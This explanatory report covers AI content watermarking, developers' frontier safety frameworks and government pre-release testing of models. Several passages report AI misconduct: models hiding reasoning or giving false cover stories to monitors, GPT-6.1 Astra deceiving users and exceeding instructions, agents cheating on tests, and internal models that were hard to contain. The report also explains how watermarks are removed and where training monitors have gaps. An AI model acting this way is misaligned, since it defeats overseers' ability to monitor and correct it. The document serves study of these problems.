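Google introduced SynthID for images in August 2023 and later extended it to sound, video and text. By November 2025 it had marked more than 20 billion items. Users can upload a video to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made or edited it. YouTube automatically labels videos that carry a SynthID or C2PA mark. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners.

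Google DeepMind ran the largest published trial of a text watermark to test whether users would notice it, and reported the results in the 2024 *Nature* paper that introduced the watermark, SynthID-Text. The company gave some users of its Gemini chatbot watermarked answers and others unmarked ones, then compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates across nearly 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by about 0.01 percentage points and the thumbs-down rates by about 0.02, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a separate controlled study, people who compared watermarked and unmarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality.

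After a trial of this size, a large loss of quality is very unlikely. The trial may have missed subtle errors, because most users never rate an answer and those who do may overlook a small mistake. It also did not test whether the watermark survives editing. When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, critics argued that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. The Gemini results support Bontcheva's claim, at least for ordinary conversations.

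Companies had commercial reasons to hesitate even if watermarks did not reduce the quality of the output. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI dropped its plans for a text watermark after almost 30% of ChatGPT users said in a company survey that they would use ChatGPT less if its text were watermarked. A legal duty to watermark reduces this problem because users who dislike watermarks cannot avoid them by switching to another law-abiding provider.

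The EU law has already changed practice outside Europe. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for all current Claude models, and they apply worldwide because the company has no durable way to limit them to one region. Anyone can check a file for Claude's metadata, but only some business customers and approved organisations, such as regulators, news media, researchers and schools, can use the text detector. The EU code permits this restriction because text watermarks are less reliable. The restriction protects people from accusations by amateurs, but it also leaves ordinary readers unable to check an article themselves.

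Each company's detector recognises only that company's watermark. IPTC notes that fact-checkers have to try one system after another. This takes time, and each extra detector raises the chance of a mistake. If 100 detectors each wrongly flagged one in 1,000 human works, and their errors were independent, at least one detector would flag almost 10% of human works. A publicly readable mark that pointed to the right detector would help. The code's second draft required one for images, sound and video, but Freshfields, a law firm, says the final version made it one of several options. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to connect their detectors in some way.

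### Reposting and editing

Metadata often disappears when people share a file. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The standard had worked as designed, but the platforms had removed or ignored the metadata.

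This makes platforms' duties as important as those of AI developers. The EU code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata. China already requires them to check for it, and California's amendment will require large platforms to show it from 2027. Platforms may be reluctant to do more than the law requires. Uuk reports that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it.

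Watermarks survive reposting better because they are part of the content itself. Copying a text leaves its words unchanged, and good image watermarks withstand ordinary compression. Rewriting gradually weakens a text watermark. If an editor replaced half of the 800 words in the example above, the expected number of green words would fall from 480 to about 440. The odds of getting that many by chance are about 1 in 380, which is far weaker evidence. The loss may be greater in practice because each word's colour also depends on the words before it.

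In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, who devised the green-word method, tested whether the mark could still be detected after people or other AI models rephrased the text. After strong human rewriting, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the mark, at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. A rewritten essay could therefore still be detectable, but a rewritten social media post would usually be too short.

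Watermarks withstand ordinary editing better than deliberate attacks. Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo reported in 2025 that an automated attack had removed Google's SynthID watermark from 79% of their test images. Google disputed the figure. Even if the true rate is much lower, an attacker can try again on any image that still carries the watermark.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) also gives a theoretical reason to expect such attacks to succeed. It calls a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without making the content much worse. It proves that no such watermark can exist, assuming that the attacker can judge the quality of content and make small changes that often preserve that quality. A request usually has many good answers, and most of them must count as unmarked, or the detector would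 constantly flag human work. An attacker who can move from one good answer to another will therefore eventually reach an unmarked one.

The result holds even if the detector is kept secret, and its assumptions become easier to meet as AI models get better at judging and rewriting content. But the proof does not show that removal is always easy, and it does not rule out watermarks that survive particular changes, such as compression. California's act requires hidden marks that are permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. Without the feasibility condition, providers might be unable to comply.

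### Honest users and deceivers

Marks work best when people want to be open about their use of AI. An advertiser can use a tool that marks its pictures automatically, and a news agency can attach a signed record of how it edited a photograph. Neither has a reason to tamper with the mark, so the mark only has to survive ordinary handling.

A detected watermark can mislead readers about how much AI contributed to a text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the case of press officers who use Claude only to tidy up what they have written. Anthropic answers that a light edit leaves few of Claude's words in the text, often too few to detect. But if an author writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it into English, Claude chooses every English word, so the text carries a full watermark even though all the ideas are the author's. A school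 or employer should therefore treat a detected watermark as a reason to ask how somebody used AI, not as proof of cheating.

Someone who wants to deceive can use an unmarked open-weight model. The program that runs a model usually adds the text watermark while choosing each word, so the published weights do not contain it. Researchers have tried to train watermarks into the weights, but anyone who downloads a model can train it further, which may weaken the mark. Under the EU code, it is enough for an open-source developer to warn users in the documentation against tampering with metadata. During the drafting, WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, asked for stronger rules on open-weight models. Stronger rules could make marks the default in popular models, but could not change copies people have already downloaded.

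From January 2027, California will prohibit websites that host generative AI systems for download from knowingly offering one that does not place the required hidden marks in the content it generates. This will probably reduce casual use of such systems, although a determined user can still download one from a site outside California's reach.

Better marking by honest companies could help deceivers, because people may start to assume that unmarked content is genuine. A deceiver could also put a false AI mark on a real recording to discredit it. The EU code requires signatories to test for such tampering, but people still won't be able to tell from a missing mark whether a text or picture is AI-generated.

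For important recordings, proving that a camera made them may be more useful than labeling AI-generated content. From 2028, California will require makers of new cameras, phones and recorders to let users attach a signed record of origin. A journalist could then show where a video came from without proving that no AI model made it. A missing record would still not prove that a recording is fake, especially since witnesses may use older phones or leave the feature off to protect their identity.

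## Developers' own safety frameworks

A safety framework guides a developer's decisions about training, using and releasing a model. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and California and the European Union have since based parts of their rules on the idea. Because the developer writes the framework, tests its own models against it and can rewrite it, critics doubt that a framework would stop a company from doing something it badly wanted to do.

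### From threshold to safeguard

In a safety framework, a developer makes conditional promises about dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It describes the level at which each capability would become unacceptable without safeguards, tests its models for that capability, and states in advance which safeguards it will have in place once a model crosses that threshold. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* adds that the developer should be prepared to pause development or release if those safeguards are not ready.

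Setting the threshold early has two purposes. A company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to judge a danger tolerable, and a written commitment makes it harder to do so. The threshold also spares the company the cost of expensive safeguards on models too weak to need them.

Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, called its packages of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

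That same month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds for severe risks. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary and had no penalties. Shortly before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) published a progress report that cited its existing framework.

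### A biological weapons threshold at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a digest of the policy, a model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use existing types of weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The upper threshold, CB-2, concerns new types.

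The lower threshold, which then had a different name, first affected a release in May 2025. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with virology tasks, questions about weapons, attempts to get around the screening of DNA orders, and red-teaming by experts. In one trial, it asked people to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that people with only the internet averaged 25%, while those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much.

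A better plan on paper doesn't prove that a novice could carry it out in a laboratory, but Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It therefore released the model with the next level of safeguards, ASL-3, which includes filters against weapons requests and stronger protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, tested at the same time, with the older safeguards.

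CB-1 safeguards have since become routine. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. In September 2026, it also treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold.

CB-2 is now the harder threshold to judge. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 and, in November 2026, about Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance.

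The most informative tests need scarce experts and a lot of time. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic depends on tests that people have to run. The newest automated CB-2 test it found, on designing RNA sequences, was in the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8. If new models keep arriving every few weeks, experts may not have time to repeat the full set of tests for each one.

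### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's versions

The table compares how the three companies address the risk of biological and chemical weapons. The OpenAI column is based on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the Google DeepMind column is based on the September 2025 version of its framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | CB-1: significant help for people with basic training to make known weapons | High: meaningful help for novices to create known threats | Help for attackers with low or medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
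| Upper threshold | CB-2: able to replace world-leading specialists in developing new weapons | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | None |
| When safeguards must be ready | Before release, with security for the weights | High: before release. Critical: during development too | Before general release, after an internal review of the safety case |

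The lower thresholds are similar, and all three companies have acted before they were sure that a model had crossed one. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in July 2025. Google DeepMind sets an alert below its threshold, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert for weapons knowledge in August 2025. Such an alert gives a company time to build good safeguards, which can take months.

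The frameworks differ mainly in their upper thresholds. OpenAI's Critical level applies during development, so in principle it also covers models that are never released. All three companies rely on words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "severe" without quantifying them. Two teams could therefore reach different conclusions from the same test results, and the developer's own team makes the final decision.

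### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

All three companies have changed their frameworks since early 2025. The table lists the main changes.

| Date | Change | Effect | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, Anthropic | Added a higher weapons threshold, for help to moderately resourced state programmes | Tighter | To make clear when models need more than ASL-3 safeguards |
| April 2025, OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and allowed weaker safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without them; added safeguards against misaligned models in internal use | Mixed | To focus on the most important risks and give clearer guidance |
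| May 2025, Anthropic | No longer required ASL-3 security to withstand employees with access to systems that process the weights | Looser | Other controls would still address most insider risk |
| September 2025, Google DeepMind | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation and reviews of some large internal deployments | Tighter | New research on these risks |
| February 2026, Anthropic | Dropped the general promise to pause alone; added regular risk reports and outside reviews | Looser on pausing, tighter on openness | One company pausing alone might not make the world safer |
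| By May 2026, Anthropic | Reworded the CB-2 threshold | Probably looser | A clarification |
| August 2026, OpenAI | Required more monitoring and stronger evidence of alignment throughout training | Tighter | A hacking incident and the skills of a new model |

Fortune (2025) reported that, under its 2025 revision, OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model with appropriate safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. Previously, it had ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The clause about rivals did loosen the policy, but part of the revision was only a change in how risk was labelled. The 2023 version rated the risk that remained after safeguards, so a model with a dangerous ability could already qualify for release if its safeguards were good enough.

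OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had strengthened its standard for when a risk has been sufficiently reduced. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, praises the new attention to misaligned models in internal use. It objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how certain the company must be that a safeguard works, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

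In February 2026, Anthropic changed a central part of its original framework. The revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. The policy keeps a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic has a significant lead over its rivals and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

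*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, replies to people disappointed by the change. It points out that the company could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if its rivals did not make similar ones. But Anthropic would previously have had to rewrite its promise in public to continue without the required safeguards, whereas now it can often continue and explain the risk in a report.

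The rewording of CB-2 attracted less notice. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to describe help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts, but now requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. A model that cut a moderately resourced team's work from five years to two but still needed the team's best virologist might have crossed the old threshold, but would probably not cross the new one. The change matters in practice because Anthropic has said that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

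### Astra at OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI's Astra models tested a safety framework more severely than any earlier case had. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the framework's Critical level for hacking. At about the same time, it was dealing with the aftermath of its unreleased models hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

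OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, and it isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other networks.

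OpenAI had previously monitored the work it considered most dangerous, but not every training run in which a model could use tools. The new system covers all such training and testing for the company's more capable models. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A model could therefore keep running for up to an hour after the system finds a problem, which may be too long if the model is good at hacking.

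Monitoring also requires extra computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of the amount used to run the monitored models. This is a substantial burden for a company competing with other developers, and evidence that the promises were more than publicity.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released the model to the public with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful hacking.

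Even the highest threshold only delayed the model's release by some weeks and led to new safeguards, because the framework's thresholds determine which protections a model needs rather than prohibiting its release. But OpenAI itself decided that the protections were good enough.

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October for use in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), but OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception. The model was willing to go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back, as Ray (2026) also reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

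OpenAI's decision is the clearest case so far of a leading developer cancelling a finished product because of its own safety tests. The launch was weeks away, and competitors were still releasing models. OpenAI may also have had commercial motives, because customers do not want an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. It would be harder for the company to cancel a model with a dangerous ability that customers like, such as skill at finding software flaws.

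The decision also was not based on any of the framework's published capability thresholds. The 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but has no threshold for deception. Outsiders could not have worked out from the framework how much deception would stop a release, and they cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra faced the same standard. OpenAI has begun to fill this gap. On the day it shelved the model, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that developers should have to document their safety argument before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in other industries.

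### Outside grades

Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They based their 65 criteria on risk management in other dangerous industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and organises responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to Anthropic's 35%. OpenAI came second with 33%, and Google DeepMind received 20%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52%.

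Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or said which capabilities would make them pause development. Setting a numerical limit is hard. An aircraft maker can estimate the chance of an engine failure from millions of flights, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. Naming the capabilities that would lead to a pause requires no such data, so the companies have less excuse for leaving them out.

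The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had a panel of experts grade seven companies for its July 2025 index. The panel used 33 indicators in six areas, one of which was safety frameworks. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. No company received higher than a D for its plans to control AI that is more capable than people.

Using different methods, both assessments found Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of other developers but still in need of substantial improvement. Both predate Anthropic's 2026 policy and OpenAI's response to Astra. SaferAI graded companies on their written commitments, so a company could score well with a strict framework that it did not follow.

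### Judging one's own model

The basic objection to these frameworks is that companies have an interest in the results of their own assessments. A developer that finds its model below a threshold can release it sooner and more cheaply, and a threshold without numbers is easier to interpret in the developer's favour. In early 2026, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had been right to release Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 safeguards, but he wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company's process for making such decisions "is breaking down". As models pass the older tests, the decision depends increasingly on the judgement of the company's own staff.

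The argument for self-assessment is that developers know their models best and have repeatedly applied safeguards when the evidence was unclear, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Anthropic's current policy also provides for outside reviewers of its risk reports, with rules on how to select them and what access they get. These reviewers can challenge a self-serving reading of a test if the company shares its unfavorable results, but they cannot stop the company from changing the threshold.

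Laws can partly limit that freedom. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, which makes it riskier to ignore a promise but no riskier to replace it with a weaker one. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the legal requirements, and noted that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. Promises found only in the Preparedness Framework are probably easier to drop.

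A company could promise that if it loosens a threshold, the change will not apply to any model it has already started testing. This simple rule would help more than another layer of review. The company could still correct mistakes in its framework, but the stricter threshold would continue to apply to the model whose testing revealed them.

### Competition

The three frameworks also depend on what other developers do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay applies only when it has a lead, and Google DeepMind says its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Each clause is reasonable on its own, since one company's restraint achieves little if others release the same capability, but together they mean that if one leading developer is less careful, the others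 may loosen their own commitments.

In 2026, OpenAI slowed its training and shelved a model without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which shows that competition does not always stop a company from holding back. But it did so after an embarrassing hack, with the government watching, and the delays lasted weeks or months. Nobody knows whether a company would hold back for a year while a rival took its customers. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that several employees of frontier companies told Axios they expect executives to put profit before safety.

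### Models that stay inside the company

The early frameworks mainly covered release, although engineers may let a model write code, run experiments and operate on the company's own systems well before then. Companies have differed in when they let outsiders test a model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) asked developers whether outside safety tests took place before or after broad internal use. One company answered that, before such use, outsiders had finished testing for hacking skills, scheming and awareness of being tested. Another said that its external tests came afterwards.

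The question became urgent in November 2026. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

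Mills's sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But their account fits OpenAI's public warning in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally were growing. The sources also described advanced models that hid their reasoning or gave a false "cover story" for it. If that is common, a monitor that only reads what a model writes will miss some of the worst behaviour. OpenAI's detectors also look at internal activity, which may help, but they could still fail against a model that is better at deceiving them.

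One proposal under discussion is to keep future frontier models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. This would keep the models away from criminals, but it would not protect against a model that acts against its developer's wishes, and it would leave a few companies with abilities that nobody outside could examine. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It said that its responsibility began in training, that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

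In their replies to Mills, Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that safeguards must start before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published six days before Mills's article, describes how the company contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protections against misuse for public release. These measures are sensible, but neither company's reply specifies which test result would make it stop using a model itself. A threshold for internal use would need to specify that result, who can order the shutdown, and how soon someone outside the company would be told.

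## Government testing before release

A developer that applies its own safety framework is judging its own product. Two government institutes can test frontier models independently, often before release. They are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the Commerce Department, President Trump told the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither institute can block a release, but in June 2026 the US government used another power to force two models offline.

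### How the institutes test a model

Both institutes get early access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US centre leads unclassified evaluations and focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

Evaluators ideally get two versions of a model. One has few or no safeguards, because a model that refuses to write hacking tools may still be able to write them. The other is the version that customers will use, which lets evaluators check whether the safeguards work. They can then combine several methods:

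- Question sets test knowledge, for example of how to rescue a failed laboratory experiment. They are quick and cheap.
- Agent tasks give the model tools, such as a command line, and a job to finish without help.
- In expert red-teaming, specialists look for ways around the safeguards.
- Trials with human users compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has made its hacking tests harder as models have improved. The institute writes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it began with chat questions in 2023 and then added capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI sorts these narrow tasks into four levels of difficulty.

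Real attacks require many such steps in a row, so AISI also builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Evaluators give the model access to the network, tell it to attack, and let it process up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

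### Results from 2024 to 2026

The two institutes first tested models together in 2024, starting with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. NIST published the results. Claude solved 32.5% of 40 public capture-the-flag challenges, and o1 solved 45%. The evaluators also tried publicly known tricks for getting around Claude's safeguards, and most of them worked.

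Those scores now look low. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task in AISI's own set, but in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones. In May, AISI tested a newer version, which also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

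The institutes also test Chinese models. In November 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was the most capable Chinese model but behind the leading US ones. Its successor, Kimi K3, came out on 16 July 2026, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test of the model's hacking skills. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, once in ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

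The table shows how often four models completed The Last Ones. The last column is a 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well.

| Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Range of plausible success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | Under 1% to 45% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 26% to 88% |

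The ranges are wide because ten attempts is a small sample. Kimi K3 and the first version of Mythos completed four attacks between them. If they were equally capable, Mythos would still complete at least three of those four about 29% of the time. A larger set of 41 tasks separates the models better. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading US models achieved full exploits, which let an attacker run any code on the target, in 20 of these tasks. Kimi K3 achieved none.

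The average number of steps completed is also useful because it counts partial success. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed all 32 steps, but it averaged 16, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos. Counting only full completions therefore makes the gap between the two models look much larger than it was.

### What a test can show

Passing a test shows that a model can do something under that test's conditions. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because its test ranges had no defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that AISI is building harder tests with active defences.

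A model's failure in a test is weaker evidence about its abilities than a success. The first version of Mythos did not complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network rather than the industrial equipment, so the result was weak evidence about its skill with such equipment. Its scores were also still rising when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker with a larger token budget might have got further.

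Tests can miss rare failures even when a model passes every trial. If a model answered 1% of dangerous requests, evaluators who sent it 300 would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing it refuse them all. At the usual 95% confidence level, 300 refusals in a row therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. More generally, after n runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, a formula known as the rule of three.

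Someone who made 100 attempts against a model with a 1% failure rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 requests, evaluators would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. The runs would also have to resemble what attackers do, because 300 versions of the same crude question reveal little about how the model would respond to a cleverer one.

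Agents can also cheat on tests, a problem that CAISI discusses on its research blog. For instance, an agent that finds a published solution online can pass a hacking test without having the skill it measures. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

High test scores can overstate how much a model helps people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

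Models of that period did well on written biology tests. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, Claude Opus 4 helped people write much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon. But laboratory work also requires steady hands, practice and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong, and a chatbot's advice only partly provides these.

The models in the trial may still have helped novices. Only about nine people completed the core set, too few to reveal a modest benefit, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The models of late 2026 are also much more capable than those tested. Governments should therefore use question sets to decide which models need closer study, and trials with people to estimate the actual danger.

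### The withholding of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Anthropic withheld the model because criminals could have used it to find unknown software flaws and to write attacks on known but unrepaired ones. Anthropic instead set up Project Glasswing, which gave early access to large technology, security and financial organisations, the Linux Foundation, and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and repair flaws before similar tools became widely available.

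This head start was short. By 5 May, Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities. In mid-July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which could sometimes complete the same simulated attack, although it was much worse at writing exploits. Withholding Mythos therefore gave defenders weeks or months. That time helps only if the right organisations have access to the model and enough staff to make repairs.

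Mythos also changed US policy. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced that CAISI would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the department had also renegotiated CAISI's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. All five companies were therefore working with the centre before the president issued any order on the subject.

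### Executive Order 14409

The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June allows the government up to 30 days to review each model before release. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Industry representatives objected that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

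The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary procedure with three parts:

1. A developer can ask whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides this after consulting other officials. The decision rests on a classified benchmark of the model's hacking abilities.
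2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government can together select the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The procedure resembles Project Glasswing, except that the government also takes part. The order explicitly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

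Some of the order's limits are deliberate. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify. The access period is tied to release, although a developer may use a model internally for months beforehand. CAISI can still test for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, but the order gives NIST only a consulting role.

Other limits look more like omissions. The order does not define advanced hacking ability or set a deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered. WSGR Data Advisor says a developer has little chance of challenging a decision based on classified evidence. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing funds and warns that storing sensitive details about models on federal systems could attract attackers.

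### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, the White House said that the framework for this procedure was final, but it did not disclose the document, the test measures or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only participating companies would receive the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

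Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented jointly on a draft of the framework. They asked to continue A/B testing, in which a company compares versions of a product, without government interference during development, and the White House agreed. If these tests involve ordinary customers, part of the public could be using a version of a model before the government has reviewed it. The framework's text is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it prevents this.

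The framework also reportedly excludes open models. This is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a review before publication is the last chance to keep dangerous weights off the internet. American companies also publish weights, so a voluntary US review could cover some open models even if foreign developers did not take part.

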